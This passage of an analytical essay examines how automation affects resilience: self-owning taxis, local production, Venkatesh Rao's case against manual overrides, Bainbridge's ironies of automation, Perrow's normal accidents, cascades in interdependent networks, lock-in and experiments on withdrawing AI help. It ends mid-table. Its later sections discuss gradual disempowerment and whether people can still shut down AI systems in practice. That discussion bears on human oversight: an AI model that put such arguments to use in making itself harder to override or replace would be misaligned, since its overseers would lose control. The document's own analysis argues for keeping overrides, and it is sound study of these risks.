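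Physical work could take much longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which there is enough computing power to automate cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The 92-year figure depends heavily on the assumptions that a physical task needs ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one, the top of the range implied by the paper's estimates, and that computing power grows by 22% a year. With a hundredfold gap, the bottom of that range, the wait would be about 35 years. If computing power instead doubled every year, the wait would be 27 years even with the larger gap.

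Binder replies that if people must still do the one task in 20 that resists automation, the workers freed from the other 19 can do it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. This is a good argument about growth but a weaker one about resilience. If a transformer fails and the few people who know how to replace it are unavailable, the power will stay out even if the grid needs people for nothing else.

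Someone also has to finance the transition. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings help to pay for new machines, so automation that cuts wages can undermine its own funding. They call it *breakaway* when

saving from machine income ≥ investment needed to maintain and extend automation.

Machines may be technically able to copy themselves long before they can pay for it. Without money, Meta-Nature would need another way to get replacement motors.

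### Local production

Saito is right that supply has become more concentrated. The OECD (2025) reports that the number of products countries buy from a narrow range of suppliers was 50% higher in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s. A town that makes its own goods is less exposed to a port closure on another continent.

An area that relies on its own production is more vulnerable to local disasters such as floods. The OECD estimated that if governments pushed production back inside their borders, global output would fall by more than 5% and more than half of the economies it analysed would become less stable. Shocks to domestic industries often did more damage than foreign ones. The estimate concerns national policy, not robot workshops, but a smaller area has even fewer alternatives when its own plant floods.

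The workshops would also need their own supplies. The RepRap, a 3D printer, can copy its plastic components. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, the remaining step is to print the motors and control electronics. Chips are harder still, since a modern chip plant costs billions of dollars and relies on specialised equipment from several countries. A thousand local pencil facilities might therefore wait for controllers from the same few plants, repeating the chip shortage of 2021.

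Software can cause the same trouble in a machine that is already built and paid for. Fisker, an American electric car company, went bankrupt in June 2024 after making about 11,000 of its Ocean model. According to Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company*, nearly every subsystem, including brakes and door locks, had to contact the company's servers periodically for diagnostics or normal operation. The Los Angeles Times (2024) listed parts, service and continued access to the software among the owners' main concerns. Although the cars were in their owners' garages, keeping them running took an international organisation. About 4,000 owners formed an association that hired experts to reverse-engineer the software, bought key fobs in bulk and sent skilled members around Europe to do repairs.

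A defender of local production can accept imported vitamin parts, because most are light and keep well. A five-year stock of controllers would raise T_h, the time before serious harm begins, to about five years for that part. Simpler designs also help. Freitas and Zachary calculate that a lunar factory built from 18 chemical elements would process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, whereas one using the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry would need 2,984. Software updates cost almost nothing to deliver, but if every facility installs the same faulty one, all of them may stop on the same day, however short their supply chains are.

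### Who gets the surplus

In the extract reproduced by the P2P Foundation, McConaghy lists the taxi's costs as "just gas and maintenance". In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, Hearn adds insurance and fees for human programmers, whose new code the taxi would test on half of its trips before adopting or rejecting it. But the car also wears out, and a taxi that gives away all its profit has no money to buy a replacement.

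The taxi in the earlier example took in $72,000 a year in fares and had $24,000 left after fuel and maintenance. Suppose the car costs $40,000 and lasts four years, so it must save $10,000 a year for a replacement. If insurance and programmers cost another $4,000 a year, it has $10,000 to give away. Other taxis can then attract its passengers by charging less, and they will keep cutting fares until the profit is too small to draw in more cars. If the number of trips stays the same, a 7% fare cut removes about half of that $10,000 and a 14% cut removes all of it.

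Say that competition stops at $5,000 per car and that there are a million cars in a country of 330 million people, about the size of the United States:

1,000,000 × $5,000 = $5 billion a year

$5 billion ÷ 330 million people ≈ $15 per person per year.

To pay everyone $1,000 a month at that rate would take 792 million taxis, more than two for each resident, all somehow finding passengers.

Even the $5,000 may be optimistic. David Bailey, a car industry specialist at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large fleets would still have economies of scale and would out-compete cars that owned themselves. Hearn's taxis would pool their spare earnings to order new cars from a factory, and each new car would pay its "parents" a share of its profits until it had cleared the debt. Money spent on new cars cannot also fund a basic income, and a fleet that gave its profits away would grow more slowly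 than one that reinvested them. Binder expects whoever controls an automated economy to reinvest most of its output to stay competitive.

Hearn's answer is that low profits are the aim. When competition cuts the profit on each of a million taxis by $5,000, passengers save $5 billion in fares. So the surplus reaches people, but in proportion to how often they take taxis, and someone who has lost a wage may not take many.

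The dividend could be much larger if the machines owned things that rivals cannot easily reproduce, such as city land or a power grid. Restrepo expects most income eventually to go to the owners of computing power, so a basic-income fund that owned a large share of that computing power might pay well. But its founders would first have to persuade the current owners to sell or donate. A self-owning grid that charged high prices to fund a dividend would take money from its customers and hand it back, much like a tax.

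### Robustness like an ecosystem's

Forests and reefs have lasted for millions of years without anyone managing them. Different species often fill the same role, so one can take over when another declines, and populations adjust to local conditions. Some human systems have grown in a similar way. Protocolized's *Theorizing Protocolization I* compares shared rules and standards, such as hand-washing and the shipping container, to the little-noticed deep-sea fish that sustain ocean life.

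But ecosystems also collapse, sometimes after looking healthy for years. On Jamaica's reefs, fishing had removed many of the fish that graze on seaweed. Sea urchins ate the seaweed instead, so the loss was hardly visible. In 1983 and 1984 a disease killed more than 90% of those urchins across the Caribbean. Seaweed spread over reefs that a hurricane had already damaged, and coral cover fell from about half of the seabed in the late 1970s to less than 5% in the early 1990s. Ecologists call a lasting change like this a *regime shift*. Removing the original cause may not reverse it. A lake turned murky by fertiliser can stay murky after the pollution falls to its old level, because the plants that held down the mud have died.

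Infrastructure can also lose its redundancy without anyone noticing. Suppose that a town has three water suppliers and that each fails in one week out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one week out of a million. But if all three depend on the same control software, and it fails in one week out of 1,000, the town is at least 1,000 times as likely to lose its whole water supply as it would be if the failures were independent.

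Even an ecosystem that survives may stop providing what people took from it. In the first half of the twentieth century, an imported fungus killed billions of American chestnut trees. The forest survived as oaks and other species filled the gaps, but Appalachian families who had sold the nuts and fattened pigs on them lost that income and feed. Hearn's taxis would behave in much the same way. When a city had too few passengers, some taxis would switch themselves off for a while, others would drive to another city to find passengers, and bankrupt ones would be salvaged. The fleet would adapt well, but the people left in the shrinking city would have fewer taxis.

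Engineers can do better than nature here by having separate teams write each supplier's software, keeping spare capacity that earns nothing, and imposing a duty to serve unprofitable customers. A smart contract could pay for some of the spare capacity automatically. But all of these measures cost money, and a machine that competes for its survival would have reason to cut them first. Something much like a regulator would have to make it keep the spare capacity. *Theorizing Protocolization I* adds that success can erode public understanding of a system, as when vaccines work so well that people forget why they need them.

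### Rule by nobody

Saito argues that people who live off nature face it as equals, and that nobody could use food to divide rulers from ruled because Meta-Nature would not ration it. He cites anthropologist David Graeber and archaeologist David Wengrow for evidence that large communities existed without a central administration before states did. This is a fair reply to the claim that order always needs a ruler. But unlike the berry bushes those people picked from, Meta-Nature would need somebody to program what it produces.

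Choosing the goals is hard to automate. Lee argues in *The Architectures of Intelligence and Garden Empires* that people make economic decisions using knowledge they cannot put into words, much as they ride bicycles without solving equations, so more processing power won't let a planner calculate what everyone needs. The essay, by a foresight practitioner in Singapore's government, is a scenario of a future in which Chinese officials allocate resources with the help of AI. The central bank still has to step in during crises the officials failed to foresee, and life can be bleak for people outside the network.

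The programmers who write Ethereum's updates also have power. Freezing the code would remove that power, but it would make their last decisions permanent. In *Introduction to the Protocol Reader*, Rao (2024) describes the aim of freezing it as a core that lasts a century or longer.

Control of a car's servers can matter more than legal ownership of the car. When the carmaker Fisker failed, American Lease bought its remaining cars and paid an extra $2.5 million for the source code and cloud services. It agreed to keep private owners connected, but nobody signed the agreement. American Lease then asked the owners' association to cover 58% of the running costs and refused to provide itemised invoices. The arrangement collapsed, and the owners lost the remote features of cars they legally owned.

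People can be dominated without anyone being in charge. In *Dangerous protocols* (2023), the writer Nadia Asparouhova argues that people absorb rules so thoroughly that they mistake them for their own beliefs, and then "there is no visible authority". Arguing with a rule that nobody administers is harder than arguing with a landlord. In notes for the essay, she expected a future organised this way to be "highly controlling and constraining", though not necessarily dystopian.

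The best defence of ownerless systems is that dissatisfied users can leave through a hard fork, so the programmers have to keep users reasonably happy. The Fisker owners tried something similar by mapping the car's internal data networks and building their own diagnostic tools, but outside suppliers had written much of the core software, and the owners could not simply replace the safety-critical parts. Leaving a power grid is harder still, because users can quickly copy the control software but not the cables. The threat of leaving is therefore weakest for the systems people depend on most. Hearn himself told the BBC that even decentralised technologies tend to end up under one or two big companies.

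States might also remain powerful. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder warns that full automation would remove that need and "could make every state a petrostate", able to ignore its people as some oil-rich governments do.

### Override

Wisconsin requires a manual override for every function of an unattended water plant. Few engineers would object to this rule, but Venkatesh Rao objects, at least to the general principle behind it. In "New Nature", he describes technologies whose laws are nearly as hard to break as nature's, and he wants many more of them.

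1. Most technologies favour people who are already powerful. If a strong man and a weak man fight over a gun on the ground, the strong man will probably get it and become stronger still.
2. The worst abuses come from *capture*, in which the powerful take over a technology and no opposing force restrains them.
3. Any mechanism that allows wise regulators to control a technology also gives the powerful something to capture. Rao calls this the "Central Dogma of New Nature".
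4. It is therefore safer to build technologies that nobody can take over, even if people sometimes misuse them.

Rao's model is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. An attacker with a $5 wrench can force one person to reveal a password, but emptying a digital wallet that needs the consent of four out of seven people scattered around the world would probably take the resources of a powerful government. Rao would rather see such technologies "running amok" among ordinary people than see a few well-meant ones become weapons for the worst people.

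The attacks in Minnesota partly support him, since the attackers got in through the technology that people use to control water systems. But Plymouth kept its water flowing because its crews could take over. These facts are compatible if it matters where the override is located. An intruder can stop one plant with a hand valve in a locked building, but may be able to stop hundreds with a master switch on the internet.

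Rao's third step is probably true, but it doesn't show how large the opening for capture is, and a small risk of capture can be worth accepting to avoid a large risk of runaway failure. He also extends the argument from cryptography to AI, whose behaviour is hard to explain or correct, and to robots that act too fast for people to regulate directly. The argument is much weaker there. A legislator may be unable to govern a driverless car from moment to moment, but the company that writes its software can still change how every car in the fleet behaves, so removing the public's override would leave the company's in place. Software can also do great harm through an ordinary mistake, without being captured, which is why blockchain users have sometimes had to improvise emergency rescues.

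Designers can keep an override but make it harder to capture by dividing the authority to use it, as Rao's wallet does. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of yielding to a bribe or threat, and an 80% chance of answering within an hour in an emergency. With a single keyholder, these are also the override's risk of capture and its chance of working in time. If any four of seven keyholders can operate it, the risk of capture falls to about 0.02% and the chance of working in time rises to about 97%. Both improvements shrink if the keyholders are not independent, for example if all seven live under the same government, or if the failure that creates the emergency also cuts off their phones.

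If changes to a system take effect only after two weeks, users have time to inspect them and leave, but a chlorine overdose has to be stopped immediately. The slow power to rewrite the rules can therefore be separate from a fast power to pause the system, which need not allow anyone to move money or alter the code. The pause might end after 72 hours unless a larger group renews it. A smart contract could enforce that limit even against the officials who hold the power, so Rao's unbreakable rules would restrain the override instead of replacing it. Someone who captured the pause power could still threaten repeated pauses, but that is less harmful than permanent control.

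A pause suits some services much better than others, since pausing a ledger delays payments while pausing a power grid causes a blackout. An override for the grid therefore has to let people take control, which is of little use unless enough people still know how to run the grid by hand.

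## Theories of how dependence weakens resilience

People may have an override and still be unable to use it. The best-known explanation is skill loss, which lengthens T_m, the time people need to take control. Another is tight coupling, in which a fault in one part of a system quickly upsets the rest, shortening T_h, the time before serious harm begins. A failure can also cascade, disabling neighbouring systems that repair crews rely on. Lock-in deters people from stopping a system even when they have the power to, because losing its service would do too much harm.

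### Skill loss

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its "ironies" are outcomes directly opposite to those people would expect. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as many of their tasks as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually include dealing with failures. They therefore face the rarest and hardest cases with the least practice.

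Skill at controlling a process by hand fades without practice. An experienced operator makes few adjustments when moving a process to a new level, and the output changes smoothly. A novice overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a novice. When the output swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. The extra corrections also take up attention when the operator has the least to spare.

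Finding the fault requires a different kind of knowledge. Operators need to know how the plant behaves, which they learn mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons don't last, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't get that time. If even a skilled operator needs that long, T_m has a minimum that practice cannot reduce.

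Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, but somebody still has to notice if an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings is a traditional remedy, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also hide a fault. If a pipe starts to leak, for example, a controller can keep the pressure steady by running the pump harder, and operators may see nothing unusual until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail in ways that operators would notice.

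In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge describes a "final irony": the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Conversely, a less reliable plant may have better-prepared staff, because frequent alarms keep operators in practice.

Bainbridge thought automation could help people in some emergencies. She cited an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot planned less when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they didn't also have to fly it. This benefit lasts only while the autopilot keeps working.

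Her remedies depend on how fast a process can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If operators have several minutes, they can take over, provided they practise by running the plant by hand briefly each shift or by using a simulator. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and she thought engineers should not build it if they cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Skill loss therefore matters little for grid controls that act within milliseconds, which no operator was ever fast enough to replace, but it matters a great deal during the hours of restoration after a failure.

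Training has limits because instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. They can teach general ways of solving problems, but Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her point to training, written procedures and design in general, any of which may enlarge the problem it was meant to solve. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her list of ironies in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* because whole societies had come to rely on complex technology.

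If the theory is right, T_m should grow with the time since an operator last took over, and fine control and diagnosis should suffer more than routine steps that a checklist covers. The second generation of operators should also do worse than the first because, as Bainbridge warned, early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. She would be wrong about the size of the effect if operators who had not touched the controls for years took over as quickly as those who practised every week. If an hour on a simulator restored the lost skill, the effect would be real but easy to fix. Experiments that withdraw automatic help can test some of these predictions, though few run long enough to compare generations.

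### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Skilled operators can also fail because they misunderstand what is happening. In March 1979 a faulty relief valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and emergency pumps started. Pressure rose in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, while it fell in the reactor core. The operators saw the rise, feared that the tank would overfill, and cut back the emergency water, as they were trained to do. More than half of the core melted. It might all have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

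The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argued in 1981 that such accidents are bound to happen in some kinds of system, however well people run them. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984. He classifies systems by two properties:

- **Interactive complexity.** The parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex. An assembly line is *linear*, because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.
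- **Tight coupling.** The system has little slack. People cannot delay a step, change the order or substitute another method, so trouble spreads quickly.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone works out what is going on. Perrow calls the result a "normal" accident because it comes from the nature of the system, though it may be very rare. A dam is also tightly coupled, but it is linear, so the cause of a failure is usually easy to understand even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can teach for an absent lecturer and the dean can reverse a bad decision the next week.

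Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Perrow writes in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, and that three had happened before. In 1977, operators at a similar plant near Toledo, Ohio, had made the same mistake with the emergency water as those at Three Mile Island, but the core survived because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote a memo urging that other plants be warned. His colleagues were still passing it around when the Three Mile Island reactor failed.

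The theory also implies a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where someone can see the whole system, but complexity requires giving discretion to people on the spot, who might notice that two small faults have combined. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both. Software that runs a whole network from one place favours central control, and as local staff leave, the network loses the people most likely to spot an unusual combination of faults.

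Researchers on high-reliability organizations studied people who seemed to have escaped the dilemma. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme activity their group had studied. They found a rigid chain of command on paper but surprisingly flexible authority in daily work, and concluded that the crews' performance "strongly challenges" existing theories of such organizations. The US Navy counted 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

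High-reliability researchers attribute such records to constant training, learning from mistakes, and a commitment to safety at every level. This is much less encouraging for an unattended plant than for a fully staffed utility, because automation has removed the people who would train and learn.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think the carrier studies actually support Perrow. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Air traffic control, another favourite example, is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Carriers also gained angled decks and mirror landing systems over the years, so organisation does not explain all of the fall in losses. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that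 the original studies looked at units that may not represent the larger organisations they belonged to.

But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic. He fears that every safety measure adds complexity, and he has good examples. In 1966 a piece of zirconium fitted inside a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Yet his argument applies mainly to redundancy (extra devices and backups). Engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the design or loosen the coupling between its parts. Some protections, such as lifeboats, work whatever the cause of the accident, so nobody has to predict it.

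Perrow's theory is hard to test because the accidents it predicts are rare, so a plant that has run for thirty years without one may be safe or merely lucky. Perrow concedes that the most famous disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle, were avoidable and came from large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. This suggests that ordinary negligence does more damage than unexpected interactions between failures. He also complains that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident never check the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Including accident-free plants in the comparison would be the fairest test of his own theory. If complex, tightly coupled plants had no more multiple-failure accidents than more loosely coupled plants doing similar work, the theory would be in doubt.

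### Cascades between networks

A power station depends on computers to control it, and the computers depend on the station for electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this mutual dependence mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published the following year.

The model has two large networks with the same number of nodes, which represent power stations in network A and computers in network B. Within each network, links join the nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. Stations and computers are paired one to one, and a node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The model then removes a random fraction of the stations and tracks the failures that follow.

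Suppose that k = 4 and a storm destroys 45% of the stations. The paper's equations give this sequence, with all percentages measured against the original number of nodes:

1. The surviving 55% of stations break into clusters. The largest holds 46%, and the rest shut down.
2. Computers whose stations have shut down lose power. This breaks up the computer network, and its largest cluster holds 35%.
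3. Stations whose computers have failed shut down as well, leaving a cluster of 28%.
4. The computer network shrinks to 21%.
5. The station network shrinks to 11%.
6. The remaining links are too sparse to hold a large cluster together, and both networks fail completely.

If the stations had not depended on the computers, the damage would have ended at step 1 with 46% of the stations still connected. If the storm had destroyed 35% of the stations instead of 45%, the cascade would have stopped with about 46% of each network still working.

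Somewhere between those two storms is a threshold. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, and p_c the value below which no large cluster remains. For very large random networks,

p_c = 1/k for a single network, and

p_c ≈ 2.455/k for a coupled pair.

At k = 4, a single network collapses after losing 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

As a single network loses nodes, its largest cluster shrinks smoothly towards zero, whereas the coupled pair collapses suddenly. With k = 4, about 31% of the pair's nodes are still working just above the threshold and none just below it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a 2020 review, attributes this sudden drop to failures that travel back and forth between the networks until nothing more can fail. An operator who judged the danger by the share of the network still working would have little warning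 of the collapse.

Many networks contain a few hubs with a great many links. Such a network survives random damage well on its own, because most failures miss the hubs. When it is coupled to another network, however, a hub may depend on a partner node with only one or two links, and the loss of that partner disables the hub too. A wide spread in the number of links therefore makes interdependent networks more vulnerable to random damage, even though it protects a single network.

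Backup power can make a collapse gradual instead of sudden. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a model of two linked networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network, as when some servers have emergency generators. The networks collapse suddenly when 80% of nodes are dependent, but decline gradually, much as a single network does, when only 10% are. The paper illustrates the theory with Italy's national blackout of September 2003, but its map shows the model run on Italian stations and servers, not a record of what failed that night.

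In a real grid, unlike in the model, electricity from a failed line shifts to the remaining paths according to physical laws and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated these flows in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. Removing an area's ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. Many disturbances that hardly reduced the grid's connectivity still caused very large blackouts, so a model that counts only connections can make a grid look safer than it is.

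The formula for random networks can also make a grid look weaker than it is. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or about 2.4 links per node. For a random pair of networks with that few links per node, the formula gives a threshold slightly above 1, which means the pair would fall apart before anything had failed. The Polish grid works because its engineers did not place the lines at random, so the formula's thresholds are no guide to how much damage a real grid can take.

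Korkali and colleagues also modeled a communications network that measures overloads and sends commands to cut supply or demand before more lines fail. They removed 5% of the nodes and varied how many grid nodes had a communications link. More links made the grid steadily more robust when communications had reliable batteries, and also when communications nodes sometimes failed after losing their local power supply. More links did harm only when the loss of a communications node immediately shut down the local generators and customers, a design they regard as far below industry standards.

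This result counts against any general claim that connecting systems makes them fragile. The narrower claim that coupling is dangerous when a failure in one network directly stops the other, with no backup, still holds. Whether a self-running service faces this danger depends partly on whether people can run it manually. When Plymouth's water system lost its communications, crews kept it running, much as the batteries do in the Polish model. An unattended plant that stopped whenever it lost contact with its control centre would resemble the dangerous case. Records of past blackouts can show how often real systems fail that way.

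### A better average and a worse outage

An automatic service can become more reliable while the people who use it become less resilient. Suppose a town's electricity supply fails 12 times a year, for one hour each time. New software then repairs small faults by itself, so the short failures stop. But every part of the grid now runs the same software, and once in five years it fails everywhere. The crews are out of practice and take 48 hours to restore the supply.

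| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 12 a year | 1 every 5 years |
| Length of each | 1 hour | 48 hours |
| Average downtime | 12 hours a year | 48 ÷ 5 = 9.6 hours a year |
| Share of time the service works | 99.86% | 99.89% |
| Times crews restore the supply in 5 years | 60 | 1 |

Automation has improved the service by the usual measures, with failures 60 times rarer and average downtime down by a fifth. But suppose that the town's phone masts have batteries for 8 hours, its water tower holds enough for 12, and its hospital has fuel for 24. These reserves never ran out under the old system, but under the new one they all run out in the same outage, and the hospital has no power for the outage's last 24 hours. If fuel suppliers take orders by phone, the hospital may be unable to call for more.

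Whether people gain from the software depends on their reserves. A barber with no backup power benefits, losing 9.6 hours of work a year instead of 12. The hospital is much worse off, because its reserves used to outlast every failure and no longer do. If all the reserves lasted 72 hours, everyone would be at least as well off as before, and buying fuel and batteries might cost far less than giving up the software. Average downtime doesn't show these differences, so a utility should also publish its longest outage and how long its customers' reserves last.

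The example also shows how a fallback can disappear through sensible decisions. In most years the town has no outages and the standby crews do nothing. The manager still has to justify paying them every year, and this gets harder as the record of reliable service grows.

### Lock-in

Once the alternatives are gone, stopping a system that works badly can cost more than keeping it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flawed control system does $1 million of damage a year. While a utility still has crews who can run the service by hand, it can replace the system for $500,000 and recover the cost in six months. After the crews have left and the utility has scrapped the hand-operated equipment, replacement costs $20 million and takes 20 years to pay for itself, so a sensible manager would put up with the same flaw.

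The idea is older than electric power. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He proposed, at least half in jest, that people should destroy every machine before machines became their masters. He added that anyone who called this impossible would prove that the servitude had already begun. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a treatise whose fictional writer admits that people stripped of every tool, and of the knowledge to make more, would be extinct in six weeks. By that standard, humans have been dependent since the Stone Age, so dependence is unlikely to be harmful in itself.

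E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines the late stages of dependence. People live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators that had allowed people to visit the surface, which leaves the Machine as reliable as before but removes the only alternative to it. Few object, since hardly anyone wants to go. Later, the music develops odd noises and the bathwater begins to smell. People complain at first, then get used to each defect. The apparatus that repairs the Machine is out of order, and no living person understands the whole Machine. When it stops, almost everyone underground dies, although some people have survived on the surface.

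In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that large technical systems work only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit them, and that people then adjust their aims to what the systems can deliver. He called this second step "reverse adaptation". Despite the book's title, he did not believe that machines have a will of their own. He also suggested a research method in which people deliberately disconnect from a technology for a while to find out how far they depend on it, as a utility does on a small scale when it runs its plant manually for a day.

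*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to AI and to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect human interests without harming themselves. Competition pushes firms and governments to delegate more, because those that hold back fall behind. Losing human influence in one area also weakens it in others, as when companies use wealth from automated production to shape the laws that might have restrained them. All this can happen without any AI rebelling, and each step may look reasonable to the people who take it. Binder's warning that automation could make every state a "petrostate" rests on much the same reasoning.

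Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, connect this with the practical problem of an off switch. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet find it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable substitute. They therefore ask whether people could still reverse the delegation in practice. By their account, this depends on whether people can find the process causing harm, see what it is doing, isolate it and get authority to act, on how many important functions rely on it, and on what independent fallback remains. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate any of these factors.

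Critics reasonably reply that institutions adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy have developed standards, regulators and procedures for managing hazards, and that this is a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. But they argue that past adaptation doesn't show that safeguards will be good enough, or arrive in time, in a particular case. They also grant that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

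Another reply is that societies do abandon systems they have come to rely on. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967, and governments phased out most of the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. In both cases an alternative was available, or became available once governments demanded it. These examples show that the difficulty of switching doesn't always prevent it, but they are weaker evidence about a system that no one else knows how to supply.

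A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* can also argue that AI systems serving their users reliably would help those users defend their interests. The systems could warn of a dangerous dependence, read contracts that citizens have no time to read, and make manual procedures cheaper to maintain. If ownership and votes stayed widely distributed, people could keep some power even if their labor were no longer needed. This argument depends on AI systems being trustworthy and on their users acting together, and neither is certain. For example, people may vote for a cheaper utility even when their assistants recommend paying for a standby crew.

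Lock-in theory predicts that a system becomes harder to leave the longer people rely on it, and that people will keep a system they know is faulty. Quick, easy withdrawals from heavily used systems would be evidence against it. One small example is Braham, which could keep its water plant off the internet after the attack because it still had two people who knew how to run the plant.

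## Experiments that take automatic help away

Skill loss is the easiest of these theories to test on people. If people who have just lost automatic help do worse than people who worked alone throughout, they may have lost the skill, never had the practice to learn it, or planned their work around help that didn't come. Refresher training would help people who had lost the skill, but it would do little for those who had never learned it.

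### When promised help fails

In a laboratory experiment reported in 2026, researchers randomly divided 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest into three groups. One group had no AI and another had ChatGPT throughout. The researchers promised ChatGPT to the third group, then told them that an IT problem had made it unavailable. Everyone did timed verbal, quantitative and writing tasks based on the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. Afterwards, the students could revise their answers with an AI model that the researchers described as advanced but that gave wrong answers.

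In preliminary results, ChatGPT improved quantitative scores but made no difference to verbal ones. The students who lost it wrote significantly less and took longer than those who had never expected it. They were also more likely to replace their own answers with the wrong ones.

The third group did worse than the first, although neither had any help and random assignment should have made them about equally able. Losing the AI therefore lowered students' performance below their unaided level. Most likely, they had planned to work with ChatGPT and had to find another method while being timed. An operator may also need time to change methods, even with the necessary skills intact, which adds to T_m, the time to manual control. A drill that staff know about in advance would not measure this delay.

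The students' readiness to accept wrong answers is more worrying, because an operator who has just lost one tool might trust a faulty replacement. But students who knew they had done badly also had more reason to accept a correction. The experiment also cannot distinguish the effects of reliance on AI from those of annoyance at a broken promise. A fourth group, whose promised human tutor failed to appear, would have helped. Each group had only about 24 students, so the result needs repeating.

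### Answers in place of practice

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems and then took a three-problem test. About half could use an AI assistant, GPT-5, on the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning before the test. The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college entrance test.

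The table shows results for the three final problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

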